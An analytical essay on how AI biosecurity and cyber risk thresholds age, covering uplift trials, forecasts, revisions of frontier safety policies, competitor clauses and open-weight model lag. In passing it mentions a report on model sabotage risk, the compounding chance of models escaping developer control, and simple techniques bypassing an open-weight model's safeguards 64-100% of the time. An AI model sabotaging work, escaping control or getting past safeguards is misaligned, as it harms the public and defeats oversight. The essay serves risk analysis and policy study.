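Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low overall success rate by treating the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. In the AI group, the success rates for the three tasks were 69%, 16% and 18%. Multiplying them gives 2%, or one or two people out of 77, but four completed all three. In the other group, the rates of 55%, 18% and 12% give about 1%, or one person out of 76, but five completed all three.

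The simple product is too low because the tasks were not independent. Participants had to pass one core task before they could begin another, and people who were good at one were probably good at the rest. The numbers are small, but the pattern matters for forecasting because an average chance of 6% may describe a group in which most people have almost no chance and a few have a good one. If cheaper inputs mostly attract people with almost no chance, attempts could double with hardly any more successes. If the newcomers are skilled people who previously lacked money, successes could rise as fast as attempts or faster.

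The trial can't show which is more likely, because it tested only novices. A METR (2026) essay by one of the trial's designers stresses that the trial covered a single kind of threat and that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run. Participants also weren't allowed to seek help from other people, so the trial didn't test organisation, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about teams is still untested in a controlled trial.

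### Wrong advice as a bottleneck

Hong and colleagues suggest that AI helped much more with on-screen tasks than with laboratory work because novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, and because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* added that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests based on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity.

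These explanations fit the tacit-knowledge argument, but a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND complicates it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices before the hands-on work began. The notebooks showed that only 29 had done so by their last attempt, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

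The higher figure may overstate the novices' practical skill, because those who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Even so, part of what looked like a shortage of practical skill was a shortage of correct information. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. This bottleneck could therefore disappear without any change in the price of materials, although it will take another trial to measure how much difference the newer models make.

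Other evidence points towards greater uplift since 2025. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants. The 1.4-fold estimate is not a reliable measure of what current models can do.

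### From laboratory success to the risk of an outbreak

Even a large increase in laboratory success need not produce an equal increase in harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial and say how various results would change their view of the risk. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

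The forecasters expected AI to help the novices far more than it did in the trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The table shows the median answers for three hypothetical results of a future trial.

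| Success on the core tasks with AI | Probability of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

When the success rate is five times as high, the risk slightly more than doubles, and when it is ten times as high, the risk is about four times as high. This is consistent with laboratory skill being one of several obstacles. But risk may also rise more slowly than the success rate because the risk figures include accidents, which might be equally frequent however much help novices get. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3% and stayed constant, the probability of a deliberate outbreak would rise almost fourfold in the 25% scenario, from 0.15% to 0.55%.

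These forecasts are opinions, and they varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. A developer shouldn't treat the table as a conversion formula, but it shows that people who had thought about the problem did not expect the risk to rise in proportion to skill, let alone to the price of one input.

### When defences get cheaper too

The difficulty of an attack also depends on what other people do to prevent it. In the bicycle town, cheaper tools doubled the attempts to 200 a year. Suppose that better locks now halve every thief's chance of success, from 10% to 5% without the app and from 15% to 7.5% with it. The town is back to 15 thefts a year, of which the app adds five. An estimate based only on the price of tools would wrongly show the danger doubling.

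Governments can make attacks harder even while equipment gets cheaper, by causing delays that the price of equipment doesn't reflect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that export controls force a secret programme to buy from scattered sources, and the parts may not work well together. Its staff then have to do more research, which exposes gaps in what they know. Inspections can help even if they catch nobody, because a programme that expects one may stop work or move its equipment.

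Defenders also buy some of the same technology. When sequencing gets cheaper, a public health agency can examine more samples for the same money. Vogel expects AI to help with disease surveillance by processing outbreak data quickly and getting early warnings to officials and the public. Earlier warning could reduce the damage from a successful attack, which would lower D in the formula from the first section and allow a less strict threshold.

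But defence has bottlenecks too. Even if sequencing is cheaper, someone still has to collect the samples, train the staff and persuade a government to act on a warning. A lower price also helps defenders only once an agency has spent the money, whereas an attacker can use a cheaper product as soon as it goes on sale. It would be unwise to assume that the effects on attack and defence cancel out.

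Each defence works only against some attackers, and defences can become less effective over time. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. Restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but against a state programme other countries must rely mostly on deterrence. CSIS considers DNA order screening and safeguards on AI models the two critical points for preventing misuse, but warns that screening against fixed lists of known dangers will become less adequate as AI improves. Making that kind of screening cheaper would allow more checks, but would not necessarily improve protection.

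Safeguards can also keep people from receiving all the help an AI model could give. Hong and colleagues removed the classifiers to measure how much help the model could give without them. A cheaper or better classifier could therefore reduce the real risk without changing the result of such a trial.

### Why cyberattacks are an imperfect guide

The cost of a cyberattack is much easier to measure. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, count the successes and record the computing bill. They can repeat the test hundreds of times, and again when a new model comes out or prices change. This makes the proposed "basket of cyber goods" feasible.

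AI prices also have a more direct effect in cybersecurity, because a model can do much of the work itself. Suppose running the model accounts for 80% of the cost of a cyber operation and 5% of the cost of a biological project. If the model becomes ten times cheaper to run, the total cost falls by 72% for the cyber operation and by 4.5% for the biological project. These shares are invented, but cheaper AI should reduce total costs proportionally less wherever most of the work is physical.

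Software also gives faster feedback. A failed attempt may take seconds and cost almost nothing, while a failed laboratory experiment can take days and use up materials, so a software attacker can replace skill with repetition. Anyone can also copy a working program perfectly, whereas the Soviet plant needed years to reproduce a process that its designers had already mastered.

Cyberattacks are common enough that investigators can compare a forecast of easier attacks with the number that companies report. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be compatible with either a constant or a rising risk.

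Even in cybersecurity, succeeding in a test doesn't cost the same as succeeding against a real target, because defenders notice intruders and repair their software. Cost estimates for biological attacks have the same weakness, and also nobody can ethically test the real task.

Biologists could still adopt this record-keeping in future trials with harmless tasks, noting the hours, supplies and AI use behind each success. They could also vary the equipment as well as the access to AI. Comparing four groups, with and without AI and with and without automation, would show whether AI and automation reinforce each other or whether one replaces the other. But detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size from AI alone, and 153 people were too few even for that.

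## How often thresholds have been crossed, revised or become untestable

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frontier safety policies at least twelve times in total, and they usually gave a reason. They mostly changed their thresholds because the wording was unclear or incomplete, or because they couldn't tell from their tests whether a model had crossed them. In explaining their revisions, Anthropic and OpenAI never said that cheaper inputs had put a threshold out of date, and Google DeepMind didn't say so for its two latest versions. The companies might have mentioned it if it had already happened.

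### The revisions and the reasons given

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The table covers every later revision by Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the third version and the 2026 update from Google DeepMind, whose second version appeared in February 2025. The last column sorts the stated reasons by the three kinds of ageing: cheaper inputs, the same help being available elsewhere, and tests that no longer distinguish between models.

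| Date | Version | Main change | Reason given | Kind of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Drops preset tests; adds a threshold for AI research | Tests and methods date quickly; better grasp of threats | Tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Reduces the levels to two; allows for rivals' releases | Lessons from testing; faster model updates; rivals | Tests; help from elsewhere |
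| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes some insiders from a security standard | Main threats don't depend on them | None |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Adds harmful manipulation; sharpens definitions | Research, outside advice and experience | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrites the whole policy | Unclear tests; politics; safeguards too hard for one company | Tests |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Readers could misunderstand it | None |
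| Mid-April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Adds a lower tier of capability levels | To spot less extreme risks sooner | None |
| Late April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Extends outside review | None | None |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Rewords the threshold for new weapons | To match the threat of concern better | None stated |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrows the AI research threshold | Hard to say when a model has crossed it | None |

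Only three of these eleven revisions fit any of the three kinds, and all three involved problems with the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. It also dropped a 13-month-old rule that called for a sixfold margin in training scale between a tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin, and that it couldn't yet predict margins with confidence. A threshold indexed to prices would need a similar numerical rule.

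OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, because the same help would then be available elsewhere. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk one after taking steps to reduce the danger.

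Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 for several reasons besides unclear tests. It described a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a single company might be unable to put some future safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy had committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, although people easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

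Most of the other revisions correct or extend a definition. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed more than any other. The company added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it in February 2026. In April 2026 it explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to what AI models can do, not to researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

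Anthropic's changelog has no entry specifically about the threshold for known weapons. That threshold covers people with only basic technical training, by far the largest group of potential attackers in the policy, so cheaper equipment probably matters most for this threshold.

The companies may have said nothing about costs because nobody was tracking them, since no policy names a price series for reviewers to check. Costs may also have made little difference over such a short period. If gene prices had kept falling by 33% a year, their average rate from 1999 to 2017, they would have dropped by about two-thirds in the 34 months between the first and latest versions of Anthropic's policy. A project that spent a tenth of its budget on synthetic DNA would have become less than 7% cheaper. Over roughly the same period, AI models went from answering questions in a chat window to running code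 and carrying out long tasks on their own, so even a developer that tracked both would have had good reason to worry about the models first.

### Safeguards applied as a precaution

The developers have generally applied stronger safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave novices the help described in its threshold for known weapons. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before.

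Anthropic was probably right not to rely on one of its own tests, which had suggested that the risk was still acceptable. In a planning trial, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, about half the fivefold gain that Anthropic had set as its limit. But the group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%. As Epoch AI noted, that was possible only if the scale went beyond 100%, and it was unclear how Anthropic had chosen the limit.

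OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks, as having reached that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI resolved its uncertainty much faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had reached only the High level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It later disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on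 its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Uncertainty about one cyber threshold lasted about a month, but in June 2026, more than a year after first applying ASL-3, Anthropic still described its judgement about known biological weapons as difficult. The main reason for the difference is probably that cyber abilities are much easier to test.

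A company can also announce safeguards before they fully work. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company failed to spot the gap for eleven months.

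### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for when a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can establish whether it has crossed it. The company had hoped that crossings would be clear enough to present as evidence to governments and other developers when asking them to act too, but its thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Although it could still apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, this uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

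Anthropic's releases since February illustrate its complaint that laboratory trials finish too late to cover the newest models. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If a trial as long as Active Site's had begun when Mythos 5 was released, participants would have finished around when Mythos 5.1 came out, and Mythos 5.2 might have been released before anyone published the results. Such a trial can still show whether an older model was dangerous, which gives a rough minimum for how dangerous its successors are, but it can't show that the newest model is safe.

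The same difficulty affects AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but reaching that conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

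The hardest recent case is the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all the teams with specialists, which suggested that it could replace some specialist knowledge. But the model was weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors. In September, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

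MCNAIR found that these judgements depended mostly on tests with people, and that Anthropic appeared to have introduced its newest automated test for this threshold in May. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold but asked what score would have changed the decision. Without an answer, outsiders can't check the decision, and each new model can score a little higher than the last without ever clearly reaching the threshold.

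### The rewording of May 2026

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons weeks before it assessed Mythos 5. The March 2025 version covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. The May 2026 version covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

The rewording made the threshold easier to cross than the February version in one respect, because it now requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19. But replacing a leading specialist is a narrower test than the 2025 test of substantial uplift, and probably harder to meet, because a model can make an expert team much more effective without replacing anyone on it.

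The change in wording could have determined how Anthropic classified Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the model could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams in developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds close to the substantial uplift in the 2025 wording, so the model might have crossed the old threshold while falling short of the new one, although the two versions describe different teams and "materially" need not mean "substantially". Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that it changed the wording to avoid a crossing.

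The classification made less difference to users than one might expect. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the general-access version of the same model, with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This resembles what Anthropic promises in its policy for a model that does cross the threshold, which is to extend its existing protections to more uses.

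Declaring the threshold crossed would have mattered more for protection against theft. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. It acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

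Revisions like this make it harder to measure how quickly thresholds become outdated, because a reader can't tell whether a model that crossed a threshold under one wording would also have crossed it under another.

### Warning levels below the threshold

One proposal made in response to the Mythos 5 decision would keep the existing biological thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover a particular bottleneck, such as planning or correcting errors, instead of the ability to complete an entire weapon. A developer would decide in advance what result would trigger each level, such as how much time a model saves in a trial or how often people have to correct it, and which extra safeguards would follow.

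The case for warning levels is that the present thresholds bias even developers acting in good faith towards concluding that a model has not crossed them. A developer can reach that conclusion by finding one step at which the model still fails, but showing that the model has crossed a threshold takes evidence about the whole process, which the developer can't ethically test. With warning levels, evidence that a model has removed one obstacle would be enough to require a response, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing.

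Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn and colleagues explain. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since suggested that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might make sense for AI research. It has not added them, and it does not suggest them for biology.

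Warning levels would have drawbacks. Each one needs its own test, and the tests for easier abilities stop being useful first. With many levels, a developer may spend more time arguing about minor crossings than preparing for serious ones. Publishing a detailed list of bottlenecks could also help people who want to cause harm, so some details might have to be shared only with regulators or outside reviewers.

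Warning levels would make it easier for a policy to account for falling costs. If a level was based on a bottleneck remaining and a cheap machine removed it, the developer could reconsider that level without rewriting everything else. The existing thresholds cover so many steps at once that it is hard to tell which part of the wording a cheaper machine affects.

### Forecasts of biological crossings

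Several people have forecast when AI would reach biological milestones, and some of those dates have now passed. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, before the survey results came out. The other forecasts in the table concern help with weapons. The last three come from a forecast published online in the second half of 2025, which gives a median date for each ability.

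| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a written test (expert survey) | After 2030 | April 2025; far too slow |
| OpenAI's models help novices create known threats (OpenAI, April 2025) | "Near future" | OpenAI took precautions in July 2025; about right |
| AI offers terrorists substantial help with biological weapons (*AI 2027* scenario) | Late 2025 | Crossed between May 2025 and September 2026; plausible |
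| AI helps novices with known threats (online forecast) | Late 2025 | The same; plausible |
| AI helps experts develop new threats (online forecast) | Late 2026 | Depends on the wording |
| AI helps novices develop new threats (online forecast) | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The outcomes for known threats are imprecise because no single date marks when the threshold was crossed. Anthropic first applied safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. In June 2026 it was still treating Mythos 5 as having the ability, but was not fully confident that it did. By September it said it judged Mythos 5.1 to have the ability. A forecast of late 2025 can't be called wrong, but neither can a forecast of any other date in those 16 months. In Active Site's trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices at most a modest benefit in the laboratory, which suggests that the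 threshold was crossed later than May 2025.

The forecast for experts is due this month. No model had crossed the threshold by November under Anthropic's current wording, but Mythos 5 may have crossed it in June under the wording in force when the forecaster made the prediction. OpenAI's forecast has another weakness because the company was predicting its own decision.

The survey forecast was wrong by at least five years. Its outcome is the clearest because it predicted a score on a fixed test, which allows forecasters to be judged fairly but is a poor guide to danger. A forecast about a threshold concerns danger more directly, but it may be impossible to tell whether it came true.

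### A rate of ageing from a short record

Anthropic took 20 months from its first policy to its first precautionary crossing in biology, and OpenAI took 19. Two events are too few to establish that a biological threshold typically lasts about a year and a half. If crossings happened independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it. But these two crossings were not independent, because the companies compete closely and tend to release models of similar ability at about the same time.

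Counting revisions gives more events but not a steadier rate. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 29 months before February 2026, then five times in four and a half months, and then not at all in the five months to early December. The annual rate is therefore about one, more than ten, or zero, depending on the period chosen. Several of the revisions only corrected wording Anthropic had written a few weeks or months earlier, so they reflect the drafting more than changes in the world.

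The stated reasons don't mention falling costs, but this too is only weak evidence that falling costs played no part. If they prompted one revision in five, there would still be about a 9% chance that they prompted none of eleven, and the chance of finding none would be higher if reviewers sometimes failed to recognise falling costs as the cause. Three years is also a short time for an effect to appear when prices mostly fall by 10% to 40% a year.

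Tests have stopped working within months, so a developer has reason to recheck them with each major new model. An annual check of DNA and equipment prices would usually be enough, with an extra one when a new kind of machine comes onto the market, since the steepest fall in sequencing costs followed the arrival of such a machine.

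## Comparing a model with what is already available

A post-AI baseline compares each new model with what people can already use, including existing AI models. This lets a threshold follow technology without a formula, cost data or policy rewrites. When a company releases a stronger model, the baseline rises at once, and the next model has to be stronger still to add anything. But this tends to make thresholds looser as AI spreads, even though cheaper inputs call for stricter ones.

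When developers compare a new model with the AI models already available, the result moves further with each release from what they would find using a pre-AI baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's policy. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers move towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

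### How small increases add up

Suppose that the risk starts at 100 units and that every new model adds 10% to the risk left by the last.

| Release | Total risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 259 | 10% | 159% |

After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59), although no developer has ever added more than 10%.

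A lower limit per release doesn't solve the problem, because developers can take smaller steps more often. If six companies each released two models a year under a 5% limit, the total could still rise by about 80% in a year (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80).

The example assumes that every increase is permanent and that each model adds something. A model that only duplicates another's help may add very little, like the second app in the bicycle town. A company can also withdraw a closed model, which people can use only through the company's own service, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, accepts that small increases can compound over successive releases and recommends that developers periodically review whether the trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release.

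Small increases are also much harder to detect. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task with the previous model and 22% with the new one. A trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If ten releases each raised the success rate by the same proportion, it would go from 20% to about 52%, and a trial would need only about 32 people in each group to detect the total increase. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. A developer that ran trials of this size only against the previous model would almost always find no clear difference, however large the total increase had become.

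### Six companies' clauses on competitors

Williams and colleagues collected the passages in which six companies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. All the passages date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

| Company | How other models affect the decision | Conditions in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to act |
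| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously; no meaningful rise in overall risk; say so publicly; stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta | Model reaches the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without it | None |
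| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models | None |

In each case, the company makes the comparison itself. None of these passages requires a regulator or an outside reviewer to confirm it, although OpenAI promises to share information that supports its claim.

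Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend than a general right to weaken safeguards, because it concerns protection against theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. The European Union's code of practice appears to allow this kind of comparison for security measures, but it is less clear whether the code also allows a developer to relax other safeguards because of a competitor.

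Anthropic's clause became broader. In 2023, the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it was enough that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that this posed a serious risk to the world.

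OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the six, but Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when the company published it. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, which prevents it from matching the weakest safeguards in the industry but doesn't set a minimum. If the other developer weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own almost as much, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

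### When weaker safeguards would leave the total unchanged

Before relying on such a clause, a company would have to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the policies of how companies establish any of this.

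Judging whether a competitor's model is dangerous is hard because developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, struggled for more than a year to determine whether its models could help people make known biological weapons. Being unable to rule out danger is a good reason for a company to strengthen its own safeguards, but a poor reason to weaken them on the assumption that a competitor's model is dangerous. Judging a competitor's safeguards is no easier, since companies keep some of them secret and few can rigorously measure even their own.

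Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can download and test them. The clauses are therefore most likely to apply when the competing model has open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

Even when the assessment is correct, dropping restrictions because another model has none can add harm if attackers don't know that the other model can help them or can't easily switch to it. In the bicycle town, suppose that only half of the 100 would-be thieves have heard of an unrestricted app, while everyone has heard of an equally capable app that refuses to help. The thieves who know about the first app succeed 15% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so they steal an average of 12.5 bicycles a year. If the second app drops its restrictions, everyone gets help and thefts rise by 2.5 a year, to 15.

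Switching to a large open-weight model can also be difficult, because it needs suitable computers and someone who can set it up, whereas a closed model may need only an account. Williams and colleagues question both conditions, and think it even less likely that a second model would give attackers no extra benefit.

The argument is even weaker for unintended harm. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use a chatbot without safeguards, so a second chatbot without them adds to the total even if the first is just as bad. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control also adds up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

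A company that relaxed its safeguards might also remain legally responsible for any resulting harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

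### The companies' case

OpenAI says it included its clause because its safeguards can do less to reduce total risk if another developer offers similar help without such safeguards. Safeguards also cost money and can inconvenience legitimate users. Williams and colleagues add that companies may fear a competitive disadvantage, although none of the companies gives this reason in its policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead relies on the company's argument against pausing while other developers continue, which it presents as a collective action problem. If one company paused, less careful developers could set the pace, and the company could lose its ability to do safety research with the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

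OpenAI's argument could justify removing a safeguard from a released model if all the conditions held. Anthropic's argument is mainly about pausing development, and it gives no reason to drop a safeguard that hardly slows the company down. Anthropic's policy is broadly consistent with this. The company plans to maintain at least its existing protections against known biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but it treats more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

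The policy also includes comparisons that would make Anthropic more cautious. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their efforts, and to delay its own development until it does. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make such a case itself. Both commitments depend on strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Version 3.4 of the policy kept an appendix on competitors.

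Under version 3.0, Anthropic must say when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

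These rules make it harder to quietly use competitors as an excuse. But the extra duties start only when Anthropic itself concludes that industry-wide risk is high, and the policy doesn't define "high."

### How fast the baseline moves

Open-weight models especially affect a post-AI baseline, because people can run them without the developer's monitoring and can often remove their safeguards. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index of ability. The gap was 64 days when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights in November, and it had grown by one day each day since.

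The open-weight baseline therefore moves in jumps. Other major releases in Raschka's comparison were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out. Averages from other groups are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

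The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from tests of specific skills and the higher one from attacks on simulated networks without active defenders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap in October for a newer model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

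The lag between closed and open-weight models can stay steady while what is freely available changes a lot. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), closed models made some of their largest advances in cyber ability in the spring of 2026. The lag has stayed roughly the same since July, so open-weight models have advanced too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published about five months after Mythos 5 came out, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

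The baseline caught up with a model that Anthropic had restricted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

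Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and Z.AI's framework describes the same release as careful. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights. The two accounts are compatible, because a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make safeguards last once anyone can modify the model.

If a threshold used a post-AI baseline and required a significant advantage over open-weight models, a leading closed model might stop meeting it within four to seven months in cybersecurity, and perhaps sooner in other areas. Gene prices, which fall by an average of 33% a year, would fall by only about 18% in six months. The baseline could therefore loosen the threshold long before cheaper DNA gave much reason to tighten it.

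These estimates depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests. If so, a company that relied on public scores would overestimate what open-weight models can do and might relax its safeguards too early.

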